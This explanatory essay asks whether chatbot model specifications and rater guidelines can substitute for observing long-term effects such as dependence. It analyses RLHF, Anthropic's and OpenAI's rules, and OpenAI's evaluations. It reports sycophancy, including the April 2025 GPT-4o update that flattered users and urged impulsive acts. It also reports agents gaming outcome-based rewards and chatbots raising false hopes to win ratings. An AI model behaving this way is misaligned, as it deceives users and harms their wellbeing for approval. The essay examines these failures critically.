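# Whether rater guidelines and model specifications can substitute for observed long-term effects on users

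## What a comparison made in one session records and what it misses

Companies train chatbots partly by having raters read two responses to the same message and pick the better one, then adjusting the chatbot to produce more of what raters pick. The rater judges the text in front of them. But people use chatbots for months or years, and this use has some delayed effects, meaning changes to their skills, relationships, beliefs or wellbeing that appear only after the rating is over.

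Developers have tried to address delayed effects on users through written rules. OpenAI has published a model specification, which describes how its models should behave, since 2024 and has revised it substantially, according to its *Our approach to the Model Spec*. Anthropic's equivalent for the Claude models is *Claude's Constitution*. Companies also write guidelines for the people or models that judge responses. One common aim of such rules is to prevent dependence, meaning reliance on a chatbot that harms the user's interests or that the user would not endorse on reflection. Whether written rules can substitute for observing what happens to users depends first on what information a rater's choice contains.

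### From comparisons to a chatbot

The training method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. They then collect preference comparisons, judgements of which of two responses is better, and use them to train a reward model (sometimes called a preference model), which scores a response to a prompt with a single number. In the last step, the chatbot generates new responses, which no rater has to read. The reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the chatbot towards responses that score highly.

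Each record in the comparison data holds a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. To turn such choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r(A)-r(B)))}$$

If two responses have equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers either one is 0.5. If one scores a point higher, the probability that a rater prefers it is 0.73. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each record, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response the rater preferred, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. If 550 out of 1,000 raters prefer A to B, the loss is smallest when r(A) exceeds r(B) by log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

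Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. Adding ten points to both changes nothing, which is one reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as a proxy learned from comparisons and not as an absolute measuring device. Likewise, if A and B would later harm the user equally, a rater who overlooks that harm still ranks the pair correctly, though some other response might have avoided it. The comparison misses any difference between the delayed effects of A and B.

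Raters also make mistakes about what is on the page. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the people who supply preference data work under instructions and time pressure, and that they may reward a confident answer that is wrong. A more careful rater could catch some of those errors, but care helps much less with delayed effects, because the text doesn't contain them. The text may also lack the history that would help a rater guess them. According to Lambert, developers normally collect a preference only on the final prompt of a conversation, and if a user starts a new conversation each time, the fortieth request can look exactly like the first.

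### A request repeated every night

Suppose a user asks a chatbot every night for help wording messages to a partner. Response A writes the message, and Response B helps the user find their own words. The values below are invented and use the same scale as the scores in the formula.

| | Immediate value | Delayed effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A: writes the message | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
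| Response B: helps the user find their own words | 0.6 | +0.2 | 0.8 |

A judge who sees only the immediate value gives A a lead of 0.2 and prefers it with probability 0.55. A judge who also knew the delayed effects would put A behind by 0.5 and prefer it with probability 0.38.

Training enlarges this mild disagreement, because the algorithm pushes the chatbot towards the higher-scoring message instead of matching the raters' proportions. Developers limit that push with a penalty for straying from the starting model. Under the usual form of the penalty, the ideal result multiplies the starting odds of A against B by exp((r(A)−r(B))/β), where β sets the penalty's strength. If β is 0.1, also an invented figure, and the starting odds are even, a chatbot trained on immediate value alone writes the message for the user 88% of the time. With the delayed effects in the scores, it does so less than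 1% of the time. A difference of 17 percentage points between judges therefore becomes a difference of 87 points in how often the chatbot writes the message.

The example makes the comparison look better than it is, because it assigns −0.5 to a single response when the effect comes from a habit that builds up over many. One ghostwritten message probably doesn't affect anyone's ability to talk to their partner, but a hundred might. The delayed effect of A therefore depends on how often the same thing happened on earlier nights, which a rater with one transcript can't know.

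Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Some users repeatedly asked for ready-to-send romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait, and accepted the texts with little or no change. In roughly 50 instances, users had sent AI-drafted or AI-coached messages to partners, relatives or romantic interests and often regretted it immediately, using phrases such as "it wasn't me". Signs that a user had acted on the chatbot's words against their own values were rare, appearing in 0.018% of conversations. That is probably an undercount, because people who regret a message a week later seldom return to the chat to report it.

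The ratings in the same study are more informative than the counts. Among conversations that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those in which the user handed value-laden decisions or actions over to the chatbot to a moderate or severe degree got a thumbs-up more often than average. The thumbs-up rate was well below average when the transcript showed that the user had acted on the chatbot's words and gone against their own values, often with expressions of regret. These are different conversations, from users who chose to leave feedback, so the data don't show any individual rating changing. Still, we would expect this pattern if a rating reflects what the user knows at the time.

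A reward model does not necessarily favour the responses that users prefer, and the one that Sharma and colleagues tested mostly didn't. It was a standard model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit responses that take over the user's judgement, generated 32 responses to each, and selected the highest-scoring response from larger and larger batches. The share of selected responses that took over the user's judgement barely rose or fell as the batches grew. Their grader was noisy, and results from artificial prompts are weak evidence about everyday use. Taken at face value, though, the result means that this reward model had learned neither to reward such responses nor to penalise them for the harm they do.

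### Where the missing information could come from

A developer who wants delayed effects to count in training can observe what happens to users, ask raters to predict it, or write a rule.

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a small example of how later effects can be observed. The researchers built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation when it happens and again when a later email suggests that they may have acted on it. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Their trust in the response changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of those. One participant had confidently passed on a chatbot's account of a workplace policy before a colleague explained that the policy no longer applied. The results are weak evidence, because there were only eight participants and homework made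 up 69% of what the extension captured. Trust was also the only one of five qualities to show a statistically significant change, and only just (p = 0.045). Forty-four hours is long enough to discover that an answer was wrong, but far too short for a lost skill or a shrinking circle of friends to show. The second rating is also still the user's opinion, though a better-informed one.

Asking raters to forecast long-term effects costs less than observing them. Instead of "which response is better?", the developer can ask "which response will leave this person better off in six months?" and have the answer the same afternoon. But the rater then has to predict how a stranger's life will go from one transcript. Raters already do this to some extent, because calling advice helpful partly means guessing that it will work out.

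Whether a rule spares raters from forecasting depends on the kind of rule. "Do not foster dependence" is an effect rule, which raters cannot apply without predicting what a response will do to the user. To apply it to responses A and B, a rater must judge whether nightly ghostwriting will leave this user worse off than coaching will. The rule makes the rater consider dependence and give it some weight in the verdict, but it adds no information about which response fosters dependence.

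Anyone can check in the transcript whether a response follows a conduct rule such as "when a user wants help with a personal message, ask what they want to say before drafting anything". Two raters would mostly agree, and neither would need to predict how the response would affect the user later. Whoever wrote the rule already made that prediction for everybody, because they believed that asking first leaves people better off than drafting at once.

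A guideline author can spend weeks on a question that a rater has to settle in one sitting, and can read the research and consult clinicians, but can't see the particular user. For someone who writes to their partner in a second language and knows exactly what they want to say, the delayed effect of response A might be +0.1 instead of −0.5. A would then total 0.9 against 0.8 for B, but the rule would still pick B every time.

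Anthropic weighs the same trade-off in its constitution. Clear rules make violations easier to identify but often fail to anticipate every situation. Anthropic worries that if it trained a model to follow a rule such as "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics" even when this didn't help the person, the model might learn more broadly to put protecting itself ahead of the user's needs. The company therefore generally favours judgement over strict rules. The chatbot must then forecast the effect on the user, and it can draw on the whole conversation but, like the rater, has not seen the outcome.

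### What a substitute would have to achieve

A rule substitutes for observation if training with it favours the same responses, or nearly the same, as training on observed effects would. This is a weaker requirement than accurate prediction, because only the choice of responses has to match. In the message-writing example, a judge will prefer B if they credit it with a delayed advantage of more than 0.2. The true advantage is 0.7, so a judge who perceived only a third of it would still rank the two correctly.

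Whether the agreement is "near enough" depends partly on how much harm the mistakes do. Confusing two responses that total 0.80 and 0.79 loses only 0.01, while choosing A over B loses 0.5 every night. The agreement must also hold for the responses that the chatbot produces after training. The algorithm steers the chatbot toward responses that the reward model scores highly, and some of these may be unlike any that a rater compared.

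Supporters of well-made rules can argue from that margin for error without claiming that anyone can foresee how a life will go. Much of the harm people fear from chatbots comes through recognisable behaviour, such as flattering users, disparaging their friends or making them feel guilty for leaving. A sensible person can tell the direction of these effects without measuring their size. A rule also works from the first day, whereas observation takes months, during which users bear the harm and the developer may replace the model. Training on outcomes isn't automatically safe either. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents trained on the results of long sequences of actions can learn to game those results, and that rewarding an overseer's estimate of future usefulness removes the incentive to do so. Its experiments involved coding, loan decisions and a simple grid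 world rather than people's lives, and the paper says explicitly that the method does not stop a chatbot from telling users what they want to hear in a single response.

Sceptics start from that exception. They argue that these rules rest on forecasts too unreliable to train on, because even a careful rater has just read the response, which can influence the forecast. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that a chatbot that raises a user's hopes earns a good rating whether or not those hopes come true, so training on such ratings favours raising hopes. In their simulated consultations, satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit to the user fell. More raters would not fix this, because their forecasts would all be biased in the same direction. The comfortable margin in the example is also no longer reassuring once the algorithm is searching for responses whose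 long-term effects look better than they will be.

Part of this objection doesn't apply to a conduct rule, since the rater only checks what the chatbot did. But a sceptic can still object that the rule's author has assumed a link between the behaviour and the effect, and may never have tested it. Training can also weaken a link that once held. A chatbot could ask one perfunctory question and then write the message, every night for a year, without breaking the rule. The developer could tighten the wording, but someone would first have to notice that the loose version had failed, even though the transcripts showed full compliance.

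## What model specifications and rater guidelines say about dependence and engagement

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules about dependence and engagement, and both combine rules about how a model should behave with rules about how it should affect users. Anthropic published its constitution in January 2026 and has since made only copy edits to the passages on user wellbeing in the website version. OpenAI has changed its text more often since announcing the first draft in May 2024 in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024). According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI added a section on users' real-world relationships in October 2025, principles for teenagers in December 2025, and further guidance on how its models should relate to teenagers in August 2026.

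### Reliance and relationships

Anthropic wants Claude to give "appropriate weight to the long-term flourishing of the user", and to avoid flattery and encouraging "excessive engagement or reliance on itself" when this doesn't serve the person. It considers reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it. This changes if they have said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that relying on it isn't in their interest. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it but should also show that it cares about the person having other people to turn to.

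OpenAI is stricter than Anthropic about relationships between users and the assistant. The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) forbids the assistant from engaging a user in any relationship that "undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". The section has root authority, the highest level, so neither users nor companies building on the model can override it. OpenAI's wording makes no exception for a person who has thought about it and prefers the chatbot's company, whereas Anthropic's test leaves some room for that choice.

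OpenAI explains the rule mostly through sample exchanges. In one, a user is developing romantic feelings for the assistant and asks whether that's okay. In the approved reply, the assistant warmly tells the user that the feelings are fine if they don't affect real-life relationships or make the user withdraw from what matters. The assistant can't see whether that condition holds, so it leaves the judgment to the user, who might know. In the rejected reply, it claims a special connection and promises to see the user "like they never could". In another exchange, a user wants to stop talking to all their friends. The assistant's approved reply allows for a short break but warns that cutting everyone off might feel lonelier in the long run, while in the rejected one it suggests that the user turn to it instead.

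With these examples, a rater can often judge a response without predicting its effect on the user. "Do not undermine the desire for human company" is a rule about effects, but a rater can check whether a response resembles the rejected replies by reading the text alone. The rejected replies are blatant, though, and a chatbot could write someone's messages to their partner every night without claiming a special bond or disparaging the partner. OpenAI also wants the assistant to help users build tools for managing their own lives instead of making decisions for them. That guidance is closer to the ghostwriting case, but a rater looking at one message could fairly conclude that the user had made the decision and the chatbot had only supplied the wording.

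The rules for teenagers are more protective. In *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), OpenAI commits to putting the safety of users aged 13 to 17 ahead of other goals, encouraging offline relationships, treating teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and setting clear expectations. Some of these commitments become specific rules. For instance, the assistant should refuse sexualised or violent immersive roleplay with a teenager and make clear that AI cannot replace real-world care. But applying even these rules requires knowing the user's age, which a transcript may not reveal. OpenAI addresses this with a model that predicts age, and applies the teenage rules by default when the prediction is uncertain.

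### Engagement

Anthropic warns that it's easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interests at the expense of their long-term ones, and mentions media optimised for attention. It wants people to return to Claude only as they would to a "trusted friend", because the friend adds something to their lives and not out of compulsion. The standard is appealing, but usage data can't separate the two motives, since both lead to return visits.

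In October 2025, the section of OpenAI's Model Spec on the assistant's objectives listed goals that the assistant must not adopt, including earning revenue for OpenAI, preserving itself and enforcing the law. The list did not mention time spent chatting, but it was explicitly incomplete. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) described the same section as a commitment to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The qualifier "non-beneficial" is reasonable, because an hour spent learning statistics can benefit the user. However, applying it requires a judgement about whether the time helped the user, as well as a measurement of how long they spent.

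This commitment also concerns what the company optimises for, which an outsider can't check by reading transcripts. A chatbot can also keep people talking without having engagement as a goal. If raters like responses that end with a tempting offer of more, training will produce more of them. In March 2026, OpenAI updated one of its models to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…". The company presented the change as an improvement in tone and didn't explain what had caused the phrasing. A conduct rule against teasers would still be easy to apply, because they are visible in the text.

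Raters in 2022 had much less guidance. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), raters judged whether responses were helpful, truthful and harmless. Harm included psychological harm, so raters already had a rule of sorts about effects on users, but they had no guidance on dependence. For borderline cases, the suggested test was which response the rater would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022), Anthropic mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

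By 2026 Anthropic was holding its chatbot to the standard of a trusted friend, who is around for years, whereas people usually deal with a customer assistant once, about one problem. But this standard doesn't give raters a longer record to read.

### What a reader must know to apply each clause

The clauses differ in how much a person reading a single transcript would have to know in order to apply them.

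| What the reader needs | Clause, in paraphrase | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| The words alone | Don't suggest an exclusive bond or present yourself as a replacement for the user's friends | OpenAI |
| The user's age | Encourage teenagers' offline relationships and refuse certain kinds of roleplay | OpenAI |
| The user's history | If someone relies on the chatbot for emotional support, show care for their other sources of support | Anthropic |
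| The user's future | Don't engage in a relationship that undermines the capacity or desire for human company | OpenAI |
| The user's future | Give weight to the user's long-term flourishing | Anthropic |
| The user's reflective judgement | Accept the kinds of reliance that the person would endorse on reflection | Anthropic |

What a rater can know about a user depends on what the transcript contains. A user who writes "you're the only one I talk to these days" reveals some of their history. A developer could also give the rater earlier conversations or a summary of them, although users might reasonably object to strangers reading months of their chats. Even with this extra material, the rater cannot see what happens to the user afterwards.

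OpenAI acknowledges that the assistant can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction, and that it rarely knows the user's full situation or what they will do with the answer. OpenAI gives this as one reason for writing specific policies, which compress many separate judgements into guidance and make similar prompts get similar treatment. This consistency is a benefit, but the policies can't distinguish between users who send similar prompts and whose long-term outcomes will differ.

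### What a person would endorse on reflection

Anthropic's reflection test helps determine whether an effect is harmful, which even a complete record of delayed effects could not settle alone, because the answer depends on what each person wants. Suppose a long study found that people who get all their code from a chatbot lose the ability to write it unaided. A biologist who wants one chart for a paper may be happy never to think about plotting libraries again, but a student training to be a programmer would have lost the skill they came to learn.

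A rater therefore has to work out what the user would want after thinking about it. When the user hasn't said, the rater needs a default. OpenAI's default is that, unless there is evidence to the contrary, its assistant should assume users have goals like those of an average, reasonable person, with a weak preference for self-actualisation, kindness, truth and human flourishing. This will be right about many people, and it would count against nightly ghostwriting for someone who has never mentioned wanting to communicate better.

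A rater who uses the reflection test still has to forecast effects, because what people endorse depends on what they know. The user who wants help every night with messages to their partner would probably approve of it if they considered only that the messages will read better, but they might not if they also knew that after a year they would find it harder to apologise in person. The rater doesn't know whether the help would have that effect, but has to predict it to apply the test properly.

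The timing of the reflection also matters. After a year of ghostwritten messages, the same user might explain that they were never good with words and are glad of the help. They may be right, or the habit may have lowered what they expect of themselves. In the second case, a test based on their later opinion would approve of the lowered expectations because the user had come to hold them. Anthropic's passage leaves open whether the earlier or the later judgement should count. Follow-up surveys have the same problem, since they collect the later judgement.

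A developer can avoid part of this problem by having the chatbot ask users whether they want to get better at the task or just want it done. Asking takes a few seconds, and a rater can check whether the chatbot did it. However, people would soon tire of the question, and those hurrying to get a message sent would answer without much thought.

### The case that people have already done the observing

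Anthropic suggests that Claude can draw on "humanity's accumulated wisdom" about being good for someone. People often see flattery, manipulation, isolation and the enabling of unhealthy patterns as corrosive. They find paternalism and moralising disrespectful, and they recognise honesty, support for a person's growth and encouragement of genuine connection as signs of care. Anthropic offers this as a way to serve people's long-term wellbeing without imposing its own idea of what is good for them. It can also serve as the basis of a bolder argument, that good rules can replace much of the observation that raters lack:

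1. For many generations, people have watched what flattery, isolation and honest friendship do to someone over years.
2. They have condensed much of what they saw into judgements about behaviour that others can recognise when they meet it.
3. A written rule can pass those judgements to a rater or a model that saw none of the outcomes.
4. The same behaviour has similar effects when it comes from a chatbot.

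If all this is true, a developer who trains on such a rule is using long-term observations that other people have already made, and only the delayed effects specific to chatbots remain to be observed.

A rule only has to favour the better response, so the argument doesn't require folk wisdom to be precise. People know without a randomised trial that a companion who turns you against all your friends is bad for you, and a rater who knows only this will reject the worst responses in OpenAI's examples.

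Still, this experience is a biased sample, because people remember the friend whom a flatterer ruined and forget the dozens who enjoyed the compliments and came to no harm. Human flatterers also usually want something, such as money, a promotion or a place in the will, so some of the damage that people associate with flattery comes from what the flatterer did next. A chatbot that praises a bad business plan has no such motive, but it can still leave the user with a false idea of the plan, so we would expect only part of the harm to carry over.

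Folk wisdom is also more useful for recognizing mistakes than for deciding when they begin. Anthropic's list includes both enabling and paternalism. Most people would agree that a friend who writes one difficult message for you is being kind, that a friend who refuses on principle is being priggish, and that a friend who has written a hundred without commenting on it seems to be enabling you. But they would disagree about whether the problem started at the tenth message or the sixtieth, which a rater needs to know to judge the thirtieth.

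Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts because language models have learned from an enormous amount of human text. The words "trusted friend" may therefore convey more than several pages of rules would. But friends also rely on what they observe. They see you over months, hear from other people how you are, and notice that you've cancelled dinner twice, which is how they know whether you need sympathy or encouragement to go out. A chatbot without a record of earlier conversations has learned what friends say, but it lacks the observations they use to decide when to say it.

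### Whether lessons about friends apply to a chatbot

The argument's weakest claim is that a chatbot's behaviour has similar effects to a person's. People learned what friendship does from friends who sleep, lose patience and have problems of their own. Such friends can't give unlimited attention, and they eventually need some in return. These conditions don't apply to a chatbot. TechRadar's *OpenAI's high-minded approach to AI-human relationships ignores reality* reports that OpenAI has noted that constant, judgement-free attention from a model can feel like companionship. It also mentions people who say they have relied on AI to the point where real relationships became harder to form, which is a possible harm from behaviour that most people would praise in a friend. We can't tell from these anecdotes how often this happens, or whether these people were already withdrawing.

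Lessons about what to avoid therefore probably transfer better than lessons about what to do. If contempt for your friends is bad for you in small amounts, it's hard to see why it would become harmless when available all night. Patient listening does people good when it is scarce, but nobody has generations of experience with a listener who never needs to stop. A developer can borrow the prohibitions with some confidence, but rules that call for warmth and support need evidence from people who use chatbots.

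In comments that OpenAI quotes on its principles for teenagers, Arthur Evans, chief executive of the American Psychological Association, treats it as established that human interaction is critical for young people's social, psychological and even biological development. He is more cautious about AI tools, saying that children and adolescents "might benefit" from them if they balance that use with human contact. The importance of human interaction supports a rule that encourages offline relationships, but it gives much less guidance on how much chatbot use is compatible with those relationships, or on whether a teenager will talk to a friend after a chatbot suggests it.

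Scale further weakens the comparison with friendship. Suppose a certain style of reassurance seriously harms one regular user in a thousand. Someone with twenty friends could use it all their life without seeing it harm anyone, so traditional advice about friendship would not warn against it. A chatbot with 100 million regular users would harm 100,000 of them. These figures are invented, but OpenAI writes in the Model Spec of systems that interact with hundreds of millions of users. It also warns there that avoiding a topic could, if repeated at scale, shut some viewpoints out of public life. The same concern applies to giving standard advice about breakups. However, a company with that many users could, if it looked, detect a harm that affects one in a thousand, which no friend could do.

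OpenAI's revisions to its Model Spec suggest that the rules draw on both old knowledge and new observation. People had long known that isolation is harmful, but OpenAI added its section on real-world ties seventeen months after the first draft of May 2024. In between, Joanne Jang of OpenAI wrote in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* that the company would expand its evaluations of emotional impact, do more social science research, hear directly from users, and bring what it learned into the Model Spec. The new section may only record what OpenAI already believed, so the delay doesn't prove that OpenAI learned the rule from watching users. But Jang's plan suggests that OpenAI didn't think existing knowledge about these relationships was enough.

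## How a written rule reaches the model and how far models comply

OpenAI wrote its Model Spec mainly for people to read. It describes how the company wants its models to behave, but not the training that produces that behaviour. A rule against fostering dependence therefore has no effect on a chatbot until developers turn it into example responses for the chatbot to imitate, or into scores for responses it has written. They do this in several ways, and each can lose part of the rule.

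### From the text to a training signal

The simplest way to train a model on a written rule is to give the rule to human raters as a guideline for comparing responses. But a comparison records which response the rater preferred, not why. Suppose a guideline covers accuracy, tone and dependence, and a rater picks the more accurate response even though it is a little clingy. The record is the same as if the rater had picked it for being clingy. The reward model can separate the two reasons only if it is trained on enough pairs in which the more accurate response isn't also the clingier one.

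Few of the response pairs that raters compare bear on dependence. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.03% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. A random sample of 100,000 messages would contain about 30 such messages. Even if raters applied the rule perfectly to all 30, the reward model might learn very little from them. The developer therefore has to search for such conversations or invent them, and must decide beforehand what counts as one. The collection might leave out someone who asks every night for help with messages to a partner, because they express no attachment to the chatbot.

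Experts can help decide what to look for. For sensitive conversations, OpenAI writes detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing the signs to look for and the ideal and undesired ways to respond. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed to this work in 2025. Some wrote ideal responses, and others rated responses from different models or advised on the approach. An ideal response teaches the chatbot more than a comparison does, because it shows what to do instead of only ranking two attempts. It also teaches whatever else the expert put in it. If clinicians tend to write long, warm replies that end with a question, the chatbot may learn the length and the question along with the concern for the user's friendships.

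Clinicians' time is expensive, so developers also have language models apply the rules. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model drafts a response, criticises it against a written principle and rewrites it. The developer trains the model on the rewritten responses. A model then compares pairs of responses using similar principles, and the developer trains a reward model on its choices. In OpenAI's rule-based rewards, from 2024, the developer breaks a rule into small statements about a response, such as "the response is judgmental". A grader model estimates whether each statement is true, and the developer adds a weighted sum of the results to the reward model's score.

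These methods can apply a rule to far more responses than people could read, but the results depend heavily on how the grading model interprets the rule's wording. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an audit of how well models follow their developers' published rules, gives an example. An OpenAI rule required the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice and admit its lack of training. When models explained how to perform CPR, the judge models marked the responses as non-compliant, although CPR might well have saved the person's life. Training a chatbot on those verdicts would make it less useful in an emergency.

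Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe a milder version of the problem at OpenAI. Their grader model graded more accurately when they added a short note to each test prompt explaining what compliance would mean there, even though the grader was already given the whole Model Spec.

Effect rules lose the most in this process. Rule-based rewards need statements that a grader can check against the response, so "do not foster dependence" has to become something like "does not disparage the user's friends" or "asks what the user wants to say before drafting". These conduct rules replace the effect rule and leave out anything the developer didn't think to list. Constitutional AI can keep the effect rule as written, but the grading model must guess the effect from the text, just as a human rater would.

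In late 2024, OpenAI introduced another method, deliberative alignment, which teaches the chatbot to reason about the rules before answering. The developer gives a model a request and the relevant part of the specification, and has it reason its way to an answer. A judge model that can read the same text filters out poor attempts. The developer then removes the specification from the prompts and trains the chatbot on the remaining reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules unaided. Finally, the developer trains the chatbot with reinforcement learning, again using a judge model to score its answers.

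A chatbot trained this way could consider whether the person who wants a message every night would like to be able to write it themselves, and could treat someone writing in a second language differently. This is an advantage over coaching everybody by habit. However, the chatbot still has to predict the effect of its help, so it can recall the rule correctly and wrongly conclude that the nightly help is harmless. OpenAI also warns that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. It thinks deliberative alignment helps with this problem but does not fully solve it.

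### When another reward outweighs the rule

Even if the rule gets through all this, it is weighed against other aims. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company scores responses during reinforcement learning for correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec and popularity with users, among other things. The weights it gives these scores shape how the model behaves.

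In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model handled memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

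An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen without any change to the rule. Suppose the signal that carries the rule scores a candid response 0.5 above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 0.6 higher. If the developer gives the thumbs signal half weight, the candid response scores 0.2 higher overall. If the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either response, and the penalty is the same as in the message-writing example (β = 0.1), training makes it candid 88% of the time. At full weight, the flattering response scores 0.1 higher overall, and the chatbot is candid only 27% of the time. The raters, the guideline and the reward model trained on them are the same in both cases.

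OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test that tracked sycophancy, and it went ahead because of the users' reaction. It completed the release on 25 April and began a full rollback three days later. OpenAI first explained publicly, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

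OpenAI's account of the update gives some support to written rules. By that account, sycophancy stayed under control until the company weakened the signal restraining it, though OpenAI doesn't explain how much of that signal came from the Model Spec. The company also recognised the fault within a weekend, because flattery is visible in the text and its written rules already called it a fault. Nobody would have noticed so quickly if the update had instead made people slightly less likely to call their friends, since that effect isn't visible in the text.

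### OpenAI's work on emotional reliance

Six months later, OpenAI reported the results of training its default model to handle emotional reliance. Its taxonomy distinguishes healthy engagement from concerning patterns, such as an exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of heightened attachment. That would be about 1.2 million people, based on Sharma and colleagues' figure of over 800 million weekly users.

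OpenAI measured the improvement in three ways, which differ in what they compare and in who did the judging.

| Material | Comparison | Judge | Result for the October model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations after release | GPT-5 as of August 2025 | OpenAI's own estimate | About 80% fewer non-compliant responses |
| More than 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-5 as of August 2025 | Grader models | 97% compliant, against 50% |
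| 507 responses in difficult conversations | GPT-4o | Mental-health clinicians | 42% fewer undesired answers |

The automated result is the most impressive, but it uses a narrow definition of "compliant". OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives matching scores of 0.507 and 0.976 for emotional reliance and explains that the metric checks whether the model avoided content that OpenAI's policy disallows. A bland reply that overlooked the user's loneliness could presumably pass. OpenAI also built the test around conversations that its existing models had handled badly. This is a sensible way to check whether a known problem has been fixed, but it guarantees a low score for the older model, so the jump from 50% to 97% exaggerates the difference an average user would notice.

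The clinicians saw a smaller improvement. OpenAI gives only the relative change, so we don't know how many answers they still objected to. If they objected to half of GPT-4o's answers, they objected to 29% of the new model's; if they objected to a fifth, they objected to about 12%. Either would be well above the 2.4% that failed the automated test. The clinicians may have held the model to a higher standard than avoiding disallowed content. They were also comparing it with an older model on a different set of responses, so the gap between 42% and 97% doesn't measure how lenient the grader models are.

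Across mental health, emotional reliance and suicide, clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable between 71% and 77% of the time. OpenAI describes this as fair, but it doesn't give the share of responses that clinicians labelled undesirable, which affects how often they would agree by chance. Two people who each labelled half of the responses undesirable at random would agree 50% of the time. If each labelled a fifth undesirable at random, they would agree 68% of the time, and 71% would be barely better than chance. At best, the clinicians shared a standard but often applied it differently, and they are unlikely to agree more closely about how a response will affect someone a year later.

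The 80% reduction measured in real conversations comes closest to ordinary use, but it depends on finding the right conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of rare cases. Suppose a hypothetical detector caught 90% of the users with heightened attachment and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else. If 0.15% of users had heightened attachment, only about one in eight of the flagged users would be among them. The 80% reduction would then mostly describe how the chatbot answers people who were never at risk, though OpenAI's detector may be much better than this one.

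All three figures measure the model's conduct. OpenAI published a sample exchange in which a user remarks that they like talking to AI more than to real people. In the approved reply, the chatbot thanks the user, says it is there to add to what other people give them, not replace it, and points out that real people can surprise and challenge them. A grader can check all of this in the text, but nobody checked whether the user then called anyone. The reply ends by asking what makes talking to the chatbot feel easier than talking to people. A therapist might well ask the same question, but it also invites the user to keep talking to the chatbot.

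The taxonomy also applies only when the user's attachment is visible in the conversation. The user who wants help every night with messages to a partner is in a relationship, asks practical questions and never claims to prefer the chatbot's company. Such a conversation probably wouldn't count as emotional reliance, so the chatbot could score 100% on this test while continuing to write the messages.

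### Later system cards

OpenAI has kept emotional reliance among its standard tests and has made the tests harder. According to its GPT-5.1 system card, the offline evaluations use conversations close to a worst case. These are typically very long, and their earlier turns contain undesired behaviour from past models. A chatbot that continues in the same tone will fail, so the tests check for drift within a conversation better than a single question would. But they can miss reliance that builds across separate conversations, as when someone starts a new chat each evening.

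In August 2026 OpenAI published its first evaluations specifically for users under 18, as well as mental-health tests with adversarial simulated users. The following month, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra, its new flagship model, performed at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every safety evaluation. Astra did better in all six categories for teenagers, including emotional reliance, although the largest gains were in eating disorders and in age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges.

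The Astra card also contains a rule about an effect on users of all ages: the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships". The tests for this rule measure the share of responses that OpenAI's safety policies don't prohibit. OpenAI has therefore turned the effect into features of a response, as any developer using a grader must. The card doesn't report whether users of the new model form fewer such relationships.

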